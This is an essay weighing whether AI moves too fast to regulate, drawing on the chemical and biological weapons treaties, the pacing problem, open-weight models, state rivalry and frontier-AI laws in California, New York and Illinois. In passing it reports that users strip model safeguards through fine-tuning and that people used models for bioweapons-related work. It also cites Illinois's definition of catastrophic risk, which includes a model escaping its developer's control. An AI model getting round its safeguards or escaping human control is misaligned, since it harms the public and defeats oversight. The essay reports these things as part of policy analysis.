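# Can AI be regulated if it moves so fast? The argument and the precedent of chemical and biological weapons

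## The question and the terms it uses

Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether law can control artificial intelligence (AI). Some argue that AI moves too fast to regulate, because by the time a legislature agrees on a rule, developers have replaced the systems the rule was meant for and copies of the old ones have spread widely. A common answer is that states have brought chemical and biological weapons under control, even though these also rest on fast-moving, widely known and mostly civilian science.

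The political scientist Joseph Nye, in Project Syndicate's *AI and National Security*, called it "a truism that technology moves faster than policy or diplomacy", but he advised policymakers to hurry up. Others answer the argument with the weapons precedent, including Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, in *Treat AI Like a Biological Weapon, Not a Nuclear One*. The institute, a non-profit, had just published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development. Javorsky argued that opposing superpowers agreed during the Cold War to ban biological weapons even though these were "highly accessible", and that biotechnology flourished afterwards.

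That answer relies on three treaties. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbids the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspection system. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and provides for inspections, carried out by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Most states have joined both conventions. *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) gives a figure of 189 countries for the BWC, and *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) gives 193 for the OPCW.

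People compare AI to chemical and biological weapons because the science behind both is dual-use, meaning it can serve peaceful or harmful ends. Lewis (2026) notes in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* that earlier efforts to restrict biological weapons even included breweries, since brewing equipment can also produce the weapons. Nuclear technology is dual-use as well, but it seems less like AI because its peaceful and military uses are easier to separate. Klyman and Piliero (2024) explain in *AI and the A-bomb* that a power station can run without bomb-grade uranium, and that enriching uranium that far has no peaceful purpose. They find no such separation in AI, where a system that helps scientists synthesise a new drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

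### Three claims inside "too fast"

"Too fast to regulate" is shorthand for at least three claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

In its literal sense, the argument is that law changes more slowly than the technology. AI systems can change substantially in months while lawmaking usually takes years, according to TRT World's *The limits of global AI control*, so a statute may be out of date before anyone applies it. Scholars of regulation call this gap the pacing problem. It is probably worse between countries than within them. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, writes that international rules need consensus among formally equal states, which can take years or decades and tends to produce the weakest text that everyone will accept. But this objection concerns timing and drafting, and better drafting might answer it. Canfil (2026), in *Convergent Flexibility*,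 argues that international law can be "remarkably resilient" to new technology, and that trying to remove every ambiguity from a text can make it harder to apply to later inventions.

A different claim is that AI is too widespread to regulate. This has little to do with speed, since a technology could go unchanged for fifty years and still be used by too many people to police. How far the claim holds for AI depends on which models one means.

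A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary today. Building one takes a great deal of training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). This requires large numbers of specialised chips, which few organisations have. Klyman and Piliero estimate that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing supply. The need for chips helps regulators, because anyone who trains a frontier model has to get them from a supplier.

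Training produces a file of numbers, the model's parameters or "weights", and running the model takes far less computing power than training it. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published that file, so anyone can copy and run it, and nobody can recall the copies. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by "fine-tuning" it, which means training it a little further on their own data, and that many models just one generation behind the best are free to download. The claim that AI is beyond regulators' reach is therefore weak for the training of the next frontier model but strong for capable models already released.

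The boundary between those cases also shifts. The economist Robin Hanson estimates in *AI Pause Regs Look Risky* that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen roughly tenfold a year over four years, with a range of threefold to thirtyfold. If he is right, more and more firms and countries can afford a given level of capability, and a regulator who wants to enforce a limit at that level has to watch all of them. Rapid progress therefore helps AI spread, though speed and spread are separate problems with separate remedies.

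The remaining claim is that rivals might be unwilling to hold back, even if lawmakers were quick and the developers few. Adam Thierer, of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, expects no major power to restrain itself while adversaries work on their capabilities openly or in secret. Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) quotes Donald Trump's post of 21 September 2026, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", and reports his argument that strong regulation would hand China the advantage. Oh's *Can the world really control AI before it's too late?* describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. All the developers might be safer if everyone accepted limits, but each fears that a competitor will break the agreement and build something far more powerful.

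Companies and countries are both racing, and people often blur the two races. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and who resigned in September 2026, spoke of developers who fear slowing down because "rival companies or countries" could forge ahead. A government can deal with much of the rivalry between companies by binding every firm on its territory to the same rule, but no authority can do the same for countries. Rivalry between countries can defeat a rule even when the technology is old and scarce. Only a handful of states have nuclear weapons, yet *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) notes that global nuclear disarmament remains out of reach, and attributes this to the weapons' political usefulness.

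Someone who answers "too fast" therefore has to specify which claim they mean. A treaty clause that still covers a poison invented decades after the signing is evidence about whether rules can keep up with new technology. It doesn't help an inspector find a hidden laboratory or give any reason to think that a government will sign in the first place.

### Two uses of the comparison

People cite the weapons treaties to make two arguments, sometimes together. The modest one is that states once controlled a dangerous dual-use technology, so such control is possible. The ambitious one is that the treaties can serve as a template, with institutions and clauses that negotiators could copy for AI. Chesterman makes both arguments, with nuclear power as his precedent. He presents it as a technology that people have mostly put to good use, and treats the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model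 for an imagined International Artificial Intelligence Agency.

Javorsky's article is mainly of the modest kind. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, leaned towards the other kind when he suggested that a global agreement like the CWC might be a good first step against weaponised AI (Fortune, 2023). He was still pressing for strict regulation in April 2026 (Tuoi Tre News, *Unregulated AI like speeding with no steering wheel*, 2026).

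The two uses need different evidence. A proof of possibility needs only one real success, achieved under conditions that were not special. A critic can attack it by showing that states cheated on a large scale, or that they gave up weapons they never much wanted. A template needs mechanisms that would also work for AI, which means specifying what inspectors would count, where they would go and which parties would have to sign. Oh accepts something like the proof but doubts the template. He writes that humanity has managed dangerous technologies "reasonably well", but that nuclear weapons come from governments with large, visible plants, whereas AI comes largely from private companies, and he is unsure that anyone could monitor it effectively.

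Much of that doubt concerns verification, the means by which parties to an agreement find out whether the others are keeping it. Inspectors can visit sites, or states can rely on their own intelligence services, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for several Cold War missile treaties. For military AI, Lamberth and Scharre suggest intrusive inspections, rules about features that an outsider can observe, such as a weapon's size or weight, or restrictions on computing hardware. The two weapons conventions differ most sharply on verification, so "copy the weapons treaties" could mean either a ban without inspectors, like the BWC, or a ban with them, like the CWC, whose inspectors are trained to look for chemicals.

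Both uses of the comparison treat AI as the counterpart of the weapon. The danger that AI will help somebody make a chemical or biological weapon is a separate but real concern. The OPCW warned in a March 2026 report, which Sofi describes, that AI tools could make it easier to design harmful chemicals. According to Business Standard, a report that the AI company Anthropic published on 10 September 2026 included five cases of people using its models for work that might help to develop biological weapons. *AI fears hasten calls for regulation* (Gonzalez, 2026) describes them more strongly, as actors who used the models to try to develop such weapons. Lewis thinks that calls for a treaty against this use of AI are out of touch with reality.

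All of this affects how urgently governments should act, but not whether the chemical and biological weapons treaties are a good precedent. A reader can believe the danger is real and still reject the comparison, or the reverse.

### Companies and states

The argument and the reply to it also concern different kinds of regulation. People who call AI too fast to regulate often mean domestic regulation, in which a government sets rules for companies and individuals within its jurisdiction. The reply is based on arms control, which Lamberth and Scharre define as agreements that states make to control the research, development, production, fielding or use of certain weapons.

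Chesterman describes domestic law as vertical, with a sovereign above its subjects, and international law as horizontal, with parties that are notionally equal. A company that breaks domestic law can face a fine or a court order. Parties to international law are generally bound only by what they have agreed to, and enforcing compliance is the hardest part. Almost all power over companies comes from domestic law. Sofi points out that the OPCW, despite its many members and its expertise, cannot make a private company in San Francisco submit its model tests for outside review.

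An argument about one system may therefore not apply to the other. "China would never sign" is an objection to a treaty, but by itself it does not show that the United States could not require American developers to test their models. Similarly, a national licensing law that works well does not show that any government would let foreign inspectors into its data centres. TRT World argues that regulation is possible within the borders of a capable state, but that broad and enforceable global rules are "almost impossible".

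Some arguments involve both domestic and international regulation, and Trump's is the clearest example. He objects to American rules for American companies on the ground that they would help China, so he uses rivalry between states as a reason against domestic law. Open-weight models also raise both issues, since a national rule cannot stop a developer abroad from publishing one. International agreements, in turn, depend on domestic law. Members of the chemical and biological weapons conventions must pass laws at home to bind their own citizens and companies, and a treaty on AI would need similar laws before it applied to developers.

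### What it would mean for a rule to work

Whether states "controlled" chemical and biological weapons depends on the standard for success. The strictest standard is that nobody breaks the rule, which the Chemical Weapons Convention has failed to meet, as has every law against theft. A looser standard is that there are fewer violations than before, or than would otherwise be expected. The loosest is that people suffer less harm than they would have without the rule, even if some parties cheat.

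Lamberth and Scharre treat success as a matter of degree. They count the CWC among the most effective agreements while acknowledging that it has violators, and they argue that even partly successful agreements can spare civilians and soldiers. Alaniz and Macosko, in Mind Matters' *What Can We Learn from History About Stopping AI Warfare?*, write that bans on weapons of mass destruction have held "with very few exceptions", and name chemical attacks in Iraq and Syria. A critic who defines success as no violations at all would take the same attacks as proof of failure. More facts about Syria would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what counts as success.

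Whether a rule works also depends on its purpose. Carnegie Endowment (2019) lists preventing unnecessary suffering and keeping certain actors away from certain technologies among the aims of regulating war technology. A treaty can do well on one and badly on the other, for instance if most armies give up a poison but a small sect learns to make it.

Asking about harm comes closest to telling a legislator whether a rule is worth having. It is also the hardest standard to apply, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule. Historians have to rely on indirect evidence, such as what states did before a treaty or what states outside it went on doing. A fair comparison also has to apply the same standard to both sides, so anyone who accepts the CWC despite its violators should not dismiss an AI law just because someone would evade it.

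How much evasion is acceptable depends on how much harm a single violation could do. A law against AI-assisted fraud can be well worth having even if it stops only half the fraud. But some people who want rules for AI fear that it could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher quoted by Common Dreams, puts the chance of that happening within the next decade above 10%. A rule that most developers follow may not be enough to prevent such a disaster.

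## The case that AI moves too fast and spreads too widely to be regulated

The argument that technology changes too fast for the law to keep up is older than today's AI. David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston, gave its classic form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that nobody can predict a technology's effects on society early in its life, and that by the time the harms appear, so much of the economy depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Adam Thierer quotes his summary in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), an essay on Technology Liberation Front, a blog that opposes most technology regulation: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." Under this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, regulators must act either before they understand a technology's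 effects or after it has become hard to change.

Collingridge thought people could manage the problem. He recommended developing technology in small steps and keeping designs flexible, so that mistakes would be easy to correct. Later writers have been more pessimistic. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that the tension between knowledge and control is deeper than in Collingridge's account, which left uncertainty mostly implicit. With AI, waiting may not resolve the uncertainty. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, describes immense uncertainty about future risks "even among developers themselves".

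Larry Downes emphasized speed instead. In *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), he proposed as a law that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Downes mostly welcomed this gap. Legal scholars have worried more about it, calling it the pacing problem, and Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, became its best-known analyst.

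*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) argues that the gap was widening because computing power and biological knowledge had grown exponentially while legislatures, agencies and courts had become slower. One of Marchant's examples is American air-pollution law. Congress wrote requirements around the ozone standard of the day, even though the same statute told the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard periodically. Once the agency did so, enforcing the requirements as written would have been absurd.

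Marchant later applied the idea to AI with Wendell Wallach, a bioethicist at Yale. Their paper *Toward the agile and comprehensive international governance of AI and robotics* (2019) predicted that regulators would usually fail to have suitable rules ready in time, and that any rules they rushed out would be obsolete "by the time the ink dries". Marchant's preferred stopgap is soft law, meaning guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards that courts do not enforce directly. But in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he reports that he and a colleague examined 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring they did what they promised.

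Thierer uses the pacing problem to argue against regulating in advance. In an essay on the Technology Liberation Front (2018) blog, he gives three causes of the problem. Digital tools build on one another and keep getting cheaper. People soon expect the newest products, so politicians who try to take them away meet resistance. And American government has accumulated so many old programmes that it adapts badly. He cites the Justice Department's attempt to break up Microsoft in the late 1990s. By his account, the case dragged on while rival browsers eroded Microsoft's position without the government's help.

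Thierer (2022), in *Governing Emerging Technology*, called the traditional governance of technological change "difficult and, frankly, unlikely". Many scholars read Collingridge's dilemma as a reason to act early, while a technology is still easy to change. Thierer objects that they rarely explain what the early rules would contain. He also expects "innovation arbitrage", in which inventors move to whichever country treats them best.

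### Months against years

People who make the pacing argument about AI have better numbers than those who first made it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's "50% time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, put the doubling time for cyber capability at about four months, using a stricter horizon at which models succeed 80% of the time.

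In March 2026 METR corrected these figures, cutting the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May it estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The trend was therefore uncertain for the most capable models. The tasks also come largely from software work, so a longer horizon does not translate directly into more danger.

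Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, have become obsolete just as quickly. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely, in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9% in a set-up with features that OpenAI had designed. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that in September 2026 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version and Epoch declared the tier saturated. A law that defined a dangerous model by its score on either test would have needed rewriting within fourteen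 months.

Legislation can take years. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023, which makes online platforms protect users from illegal and harmful material, took about eight years from the first idea. Liz Kendall, as technology secretary, called this "unacceptably slow" in July 2026, according to Figueiredo's *UK online safety rules outpaced by AI, may need yearly review* (2026). She had already told LBC, a British radio station, that technology was "moving unbelievably fast". The Act also leaves out some chatbots, because it covers only those that count as user-to-user services or search services, according to the law firm CMS's *UK weighs up tighter rules for AI chatbots amid child safety concerns* (2025).

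The sceptics' concern is that AI will change greatly while a law is being written. If time horizons double every four months and a bill takes two years to pass, models will by then have horizons 64 times as long as when drafting began. Over eight years the same rate would give 24 doublings, a factor of about 17 million, which is a good reason to doubt that the trend will last that long. But even with a much slower trend, lawmakers would have to guess what the finished statute will apply to.

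A debate in the United States Senate in September 2026 illustrated Collingridge's dilemma. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) describes how John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, tried to fast-track a bill that would require developers of advanced AI to build in a way to shut it down. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected that Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch in software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay. Collingridge would have seen merit in both Paul's worry about acting in ignorance and Kennedy's worry about acting too late.

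People who agree that AI is moving fast often disagree about what to do. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in November 2026 that frontier models were advancing "much faster than anyone expected" and concluded that elected governments must shape the technology. Alex Sobel, who chairs Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made a similar observation in LBC's *UK 'ill-euipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI, committee warns* and called for a new AI law and a single regulator. Speed alone is therefore at least as good a reason to make laws faster as it is to give up on regulation.

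### Copies that nobody can recall

Speed would matter less if a few companies kept every capable model to themselves, but some developers publish their weights and permanently give up control of them. An early 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, argues that software in general is hard to contain because it is a form of knowledge, and governments find it very hard to stop knowledge from spreading. The essay objects to regulating only the leading developers because "today's frontier is tomorrow's old news". In late 2023, the French start-up Mistral released an open model that matched OpenAI's 2022 system GPT-3.5 on benchmarks, with about a quarter of the parameters.

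The essay also argues that a limit on training compute may not help. Suppose a law covers every model trained with more than a set number of operations. If a better design cuts the computing needed by 10%, developers can build an equally capable model below the limit. Regulators could lower the limit by 10%, but the improvement may work only for some models in some circumstances. Some useful scientific models are also tiny compared with frontier models. Training CodonBERT, which designs mRNA sequences, took four graphics processors, which cost $15,000 to $20,000 in total to buy or about $1,000 to rent for the time needed. To keep such tools from a determined attacker, a government would have to remove the data, the software and the open models from the internet. According to the essay, this would require something like China's Great Firewall.

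A rule that binds only the leading firms can therefore control who has a particular ability for only a limited time. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones. If a government made the leading American developers block help with a certain kind of cyberattack, and they all complied perfectly, somebody would still publish an open model of similar ability about four months later, by that estimate. Once users had removed its safeguards, the rule would no longer control who has that ability, though it would still cover the stronger closed models released since.

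A four-month delay can be useful, because software companies could use the time to find and repair flaws before attackers get a comparable tool. It is much less useful against a danger with no quick repair, such as help in making a pathogen. A badly designed rule could also shorten the delay. If the leading firms had to spend three months testing each model before release while open developers carried on as before, the firms would lose most of their lead.

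The four-month figure is an imperfect guide because it describes models in general, and the gap may be longer or shorter for the particular skill that worries a regulator. The gap also depends on what developers publish. If the makers of the best open models stopped releasing their weights, the gap would grow and a rule on the leading firms would stay effective for longer, though models already released would remain available.

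National borders make AI harder to regulate. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, reports that Jonathan Reynolds, Britain's business secretary, thinks domestic legislation cannot slow the most advanced AI. Reynolds said in December 2026 that it is "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear. The British public mostly uses other countries' models, and TRT World makes the same point about any country in that position. When foreign companies train and host a country's critical AI systems, its regulators lose the power to audit or modify them.

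### Whoever holds back loses ground

Sceptics argue that if a government bound its own developers anyway, companies and talented people would go elsewhere and rivals would pull ahead. Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'* reported in September 2026 that Trump's claim that regulation would help China is common among American opponents of domestic rules. After Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development that month, Trump complained in a post of a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres, according to LBC's *The UK 'needs access' to US and Chinese AI models*.

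Such statements show what politicians find persuasive, but what governments have done is stronger evidence. Tech Monitor reports that the British government delayed its first AI bill because it wanted to stay in line with the United States and avoid rules that might deter AI companies from expanding in Britain. By December 2026 ministers had decided to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Australia also backed away from regulating AI, though apparently more because it hoped for growth than because it feared a rival. Startup Daily's *The Australian government is backing away from its AI regulation plans* (2025) reports that the country's Productivity Commission, which advises on economic policy, had called for AI laws to be "a last resort".

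Waiting for other countries brings back the problem of speed. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Burnham wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at its summit in November 2027. He announced this a year ahead, and if models' time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will double three times in that year. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, he acknowledged that the world could not wait until the summit to act. The same report quotes a letter to him from AISI, which says there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

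Companies feel the pressure too. Elon Musk, who runs a rival developer, and Sam Altman of OpenAI backed Amodei's call for a slower pace. Their support fits Oh's prisoner's dilemma, since the slowdown would also apply to their competitors.

### The danger of acting too early

Sceptics also object that rules made before anyone understands a technology are likely to regulate the wrong thing and are hard to remove afterwards. This objection would apply even if lawmakers were quick. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, argues that "the instinct to legislate outruns its justification".

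Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute makes an economic version of this argument in *Is AI Moving Too Fast or Is Regulation?*, published in The Dispatch in early 2025. He borrows the idea of a real option, which in finance is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. A firm that is unsure about a new factory can build it now or wait until it knows more, and being able to wait is valuable. Rinehart argues that regulators are in the same position. Passing a law today uses up the chance to pass a better-informed one next year, so the law's benefits have to exceed its direct costs plus the value of waiting. He thought American states were ignoring this. One tracking company had counted 636 state AI bills in 2024, and 444 were already pending before the end of January 2025.

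Rinehart thinks that waiting would not leave AI unregulated, because consumer-protection and anti-discrimination law already apply to it. He would have legislators fill gaps in those laws before writing new ones. Others doubt that this is enough. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament (2026), one speaker rejected the claim that it was too soon to legislate. The speaker pointed to young people whom AI screens out of job applications without their knowledge, and who would have little redress even if they knew.

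The sceptics' favourite example of a premature fear is biological terrorism. *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats*, published in April 2024 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, describes how that fear rose and faded. In 2023 experts warned that chatbots could give inexperienced people step-by-step help with dangerous pathogens, and some called for a ban on open-source language models. In January 2024 the research organisation RAND reported that the current generation of models did not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. OpenAI found that GPT-4 at most mildly improved the accuracy of people's answers about creating a biological threat. ITIF concluded that a ban would have been "a severe overreaction".

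ITIF was right that the evidence in early 2024 was thin, and a ban on the open models of 2023, which were weak by present standards, would probably have done more harm than good. But ITIF also presented the question as largely settled by experts, based on tests of models that are now obsolete. In June 2026 Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company still judged that the model fell short of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. This is a developer's assessment of its own product, and it concerns capable groups, whereas the warnings of 2023 were mostly about amateurs, and only laboratory trials can properly test how much AI helps them. Even so, it shows that the question reopened within about two years, and that rapid change in AI can make reassuring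 studies outdated as well as laws.

Rinehart's reasoning has a related weakness. The option to wait is valuable only while the choice stays open. It stays open for hiring software and medical devices, because a regulator can later require changes to these products or withdraw them from sale. It closes once a developer releases a model's weights. If a government takes a year to decide that developers may not publish models with a certain ability, it cannot recall the ones published during that year.

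### The argument premise by premise

Put together, the case runs roughly like this:

1. The abilities of AI models change greatly within months.
2. Legislatures need years to pass or replace a statute.
3. Within months of a leading firm building a model, somebody else publishes one of similar ability, and nobody can recall it.
4. A state or firm that holds back loses ground to its rivals, so some important developers will always stay outside any rule.
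5. Lawmakers cannot foresee the harms early on, so early rules write mistaken fears into law.
6. Therefore AI cannot be regulated.

The evidence for the first two premises is good, but they show only that a statute will go out of date if it depends on technical details that change. Britain's Online Safety Act had this problem with chatbots. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* describes two Acts of April 2026 that let ministers amend the Online Safety Act by secondary legislation, which means rules that ministers make without a new statute. Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026) records Kendall telling MPs in May that she had already made it a legal requirement for chatbots to protect users from illegal content. The fix came about two and a half years after the original Act, which is slow by the standards of AI, but ministers can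 now make the next change faster.

The premise about mistaken early rules is advice about when to regulate, so it does not support the conclusion that AI cannot be regulated. Someone who wants to wait for better evidence before regulating must believe that regulation will be possible later.

The remaining premises are spread and rivalry. A published model cannot be recalled, but a law can require developers not to publish dangerous ones. If every government with capable developers on its territory restricted the release of dangerous models, the four-month lag would stop mattering for new ones. The lag defeats a rule only if someone outside the rule keeps publishing, and sceptics think someone always will because of rivalry. The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise about rivalry, which also has the weakest evidence because it predicts what governments will refuse to do. Britain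 delayed its bill because ministers judged the disadvantages of acting alone too great, and they could judge differently if other governments acted too, or if the harm became plain.

The five premises, if true, show that AI is hard to regulate well, but not that it cannot be regulated. To conclude that it cannot, the argument needs a further premise, that a rule is worthless if it arrives late, needs frequent revision or misses some developers. Few people would accept that premise about tax law or speed limits.

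Most of the writers who built the case don't accept it themselves. Thierer wrote in Technology Liberation Front that some technologies could do enough harm to need "a certain degree of regulatory oversight". He also rejects hard technological determinism, the belief that technology advances by its own logic whatever society does, and the site's *Three Short Responses to the Pacing Problem* (2018) traces part of the worry about pacing to that belief. Marchant and Wallach, in Issues in Science and Technology's *Coordinating Technology Governance*, call traditional regulation too slow and too limited to oversee new technologies by itself, but add that it "must still play an essential role". Marchant's own remedies include laws that expire unless renewed, compulsory reviews, and rules that set broad principles instead of detailed requirements. The Hyperdimensional essay argues that mandatory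 standards can work for AI in medicine or finance, and favours controlling laboratory equipment and DNA synthesis to fight biological attacks. Wallach has since moved further towards binding rules. *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, which he wrote with Reuel and Kaspersen, says that AI demands a high degree of cooperation, oversight and regulation, and treats soft law as a tool to use while governments are too slow to agree on an enforceable regime.

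The missing premise is most plausible where a single evasion could be catastrophic, for example if one uncontrolled model helped someone start a pandemic. A sceptic who limits the argument to such dangers has a serious case.

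## The case that AI can be regulated all the same

People who think governments can regulate AI make either a broad case or a narrow one. The broad case is that governments can regulate AI developers much as they regulate drug makers or airlines, by placing duties on the companies. The narrow case is that AI as a whole is too varied to control, but governments can control particular uses, such as weapons that choose their own targets.

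Illinois adopted a law on the most capable AI models in July 2026. According to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), Daniel Didech, a Democratic state legislator, said that cars, electricity and air travel had all brought both benefits and real risks, and that government had responded to each with safeguards instead of a ban. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026) describes reports in May 2026 that even the Trump administration, which opposes most AI rules, might require developers to get government clearance before releasing certain frontier models. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, compared the idea to how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews new medicines.

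### A few companies, suppliers and sites

Governments can regulate drugs and aircraft partly because few organisations can make them, and few can make frontier models. Illinois's law applies to developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations (a hundred million billion billion), and National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) estimates that this covers only a handful of companies today. The heaviest duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a university laboratory or a small start-up would not face them.

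These companies depend on a few chip suppliers, which gives governments another way to influence them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes American licensing records that list nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips approved for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. No government can count copies of a program in this way. But companies can get around the controls. American officials spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, on suspicion of smuggling, and added it to their list of restricted foreign firms only in November 2026. Chinese developers could also rent access to restricted chips in other countries, a loophole that the Commerce Department addressed with an interim rule the same month.

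The sites are also very large. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (September 2026) lists Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A company can't easily hide or move a site that size, which is why many proposals for monitoring AI start with data centres. None of this helps with open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

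### Duties on the company

The broad case for regulating AI is that rules about what a company does avoid much of the pacing problem. A company can test its systems, report accidents and let an auditor look at its records whatever it is building that year.

Illinois's law, for example, requires each developer to set its own thresholds for deciding when a model might be capable of causing a catastrophe, review them every year, and publish and justify any important change within 30 days. Because the law names no benchmark, it does not have to be amended when models outgrow a developer's tests and the developer needs new ones. The law's main technical number is the limit of 10²⁶ operations, which more efficient training could make obsolete. From 2029 a state agency must report every year on whether the law needs updating.

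Fathom (2026), an American non-profit, recommends going further. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, accepts the sceptics' starting point, saying that AI "moves faster than any law can keep up with". He concludes that the law should require companies to reduce catastrophic risk adequately but not specify how. Competing private organisations, licensed by the government, would check whether companies had done so, improving their methods as the science improves. The government could revoke the licence of any organisation whose checks failed in practice. Fathom developed this model and campaigns for it, so it is not a neutral judge. The scheme also leaves the hardest question, how much safety is adequate, to these organisations. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to Illinois's audits on related grounds, saying they would require private actors to make "highly subjective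 determinations".

### What three American states require

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws of this kind. Illinois's is the most demanding. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026). The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

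Under the bill's text, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must:

- publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, what it does about them and how it protects unreleased weights from theft;
- hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance;
- publish a report on each new frontier model by the time of release, with a summary of the risk assessments;
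- send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months;
- report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers do not need a framework or an audit until 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, confirms the 2028 date for frameworks. Summaries disagree about when incident reports become mandatory. National Law Review gives 2028, but the bill sets no separate date for them, which suggests 2027.

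Illinois modelled much of its law on California's and New York's, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) in December 2025. After amendments in March 2026, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Like the Illinois law, both require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. They differ from it mainly on audits. WTOP News reports that New York requires only one, when a developer first becomes large enough to be covered, and that California requires none.

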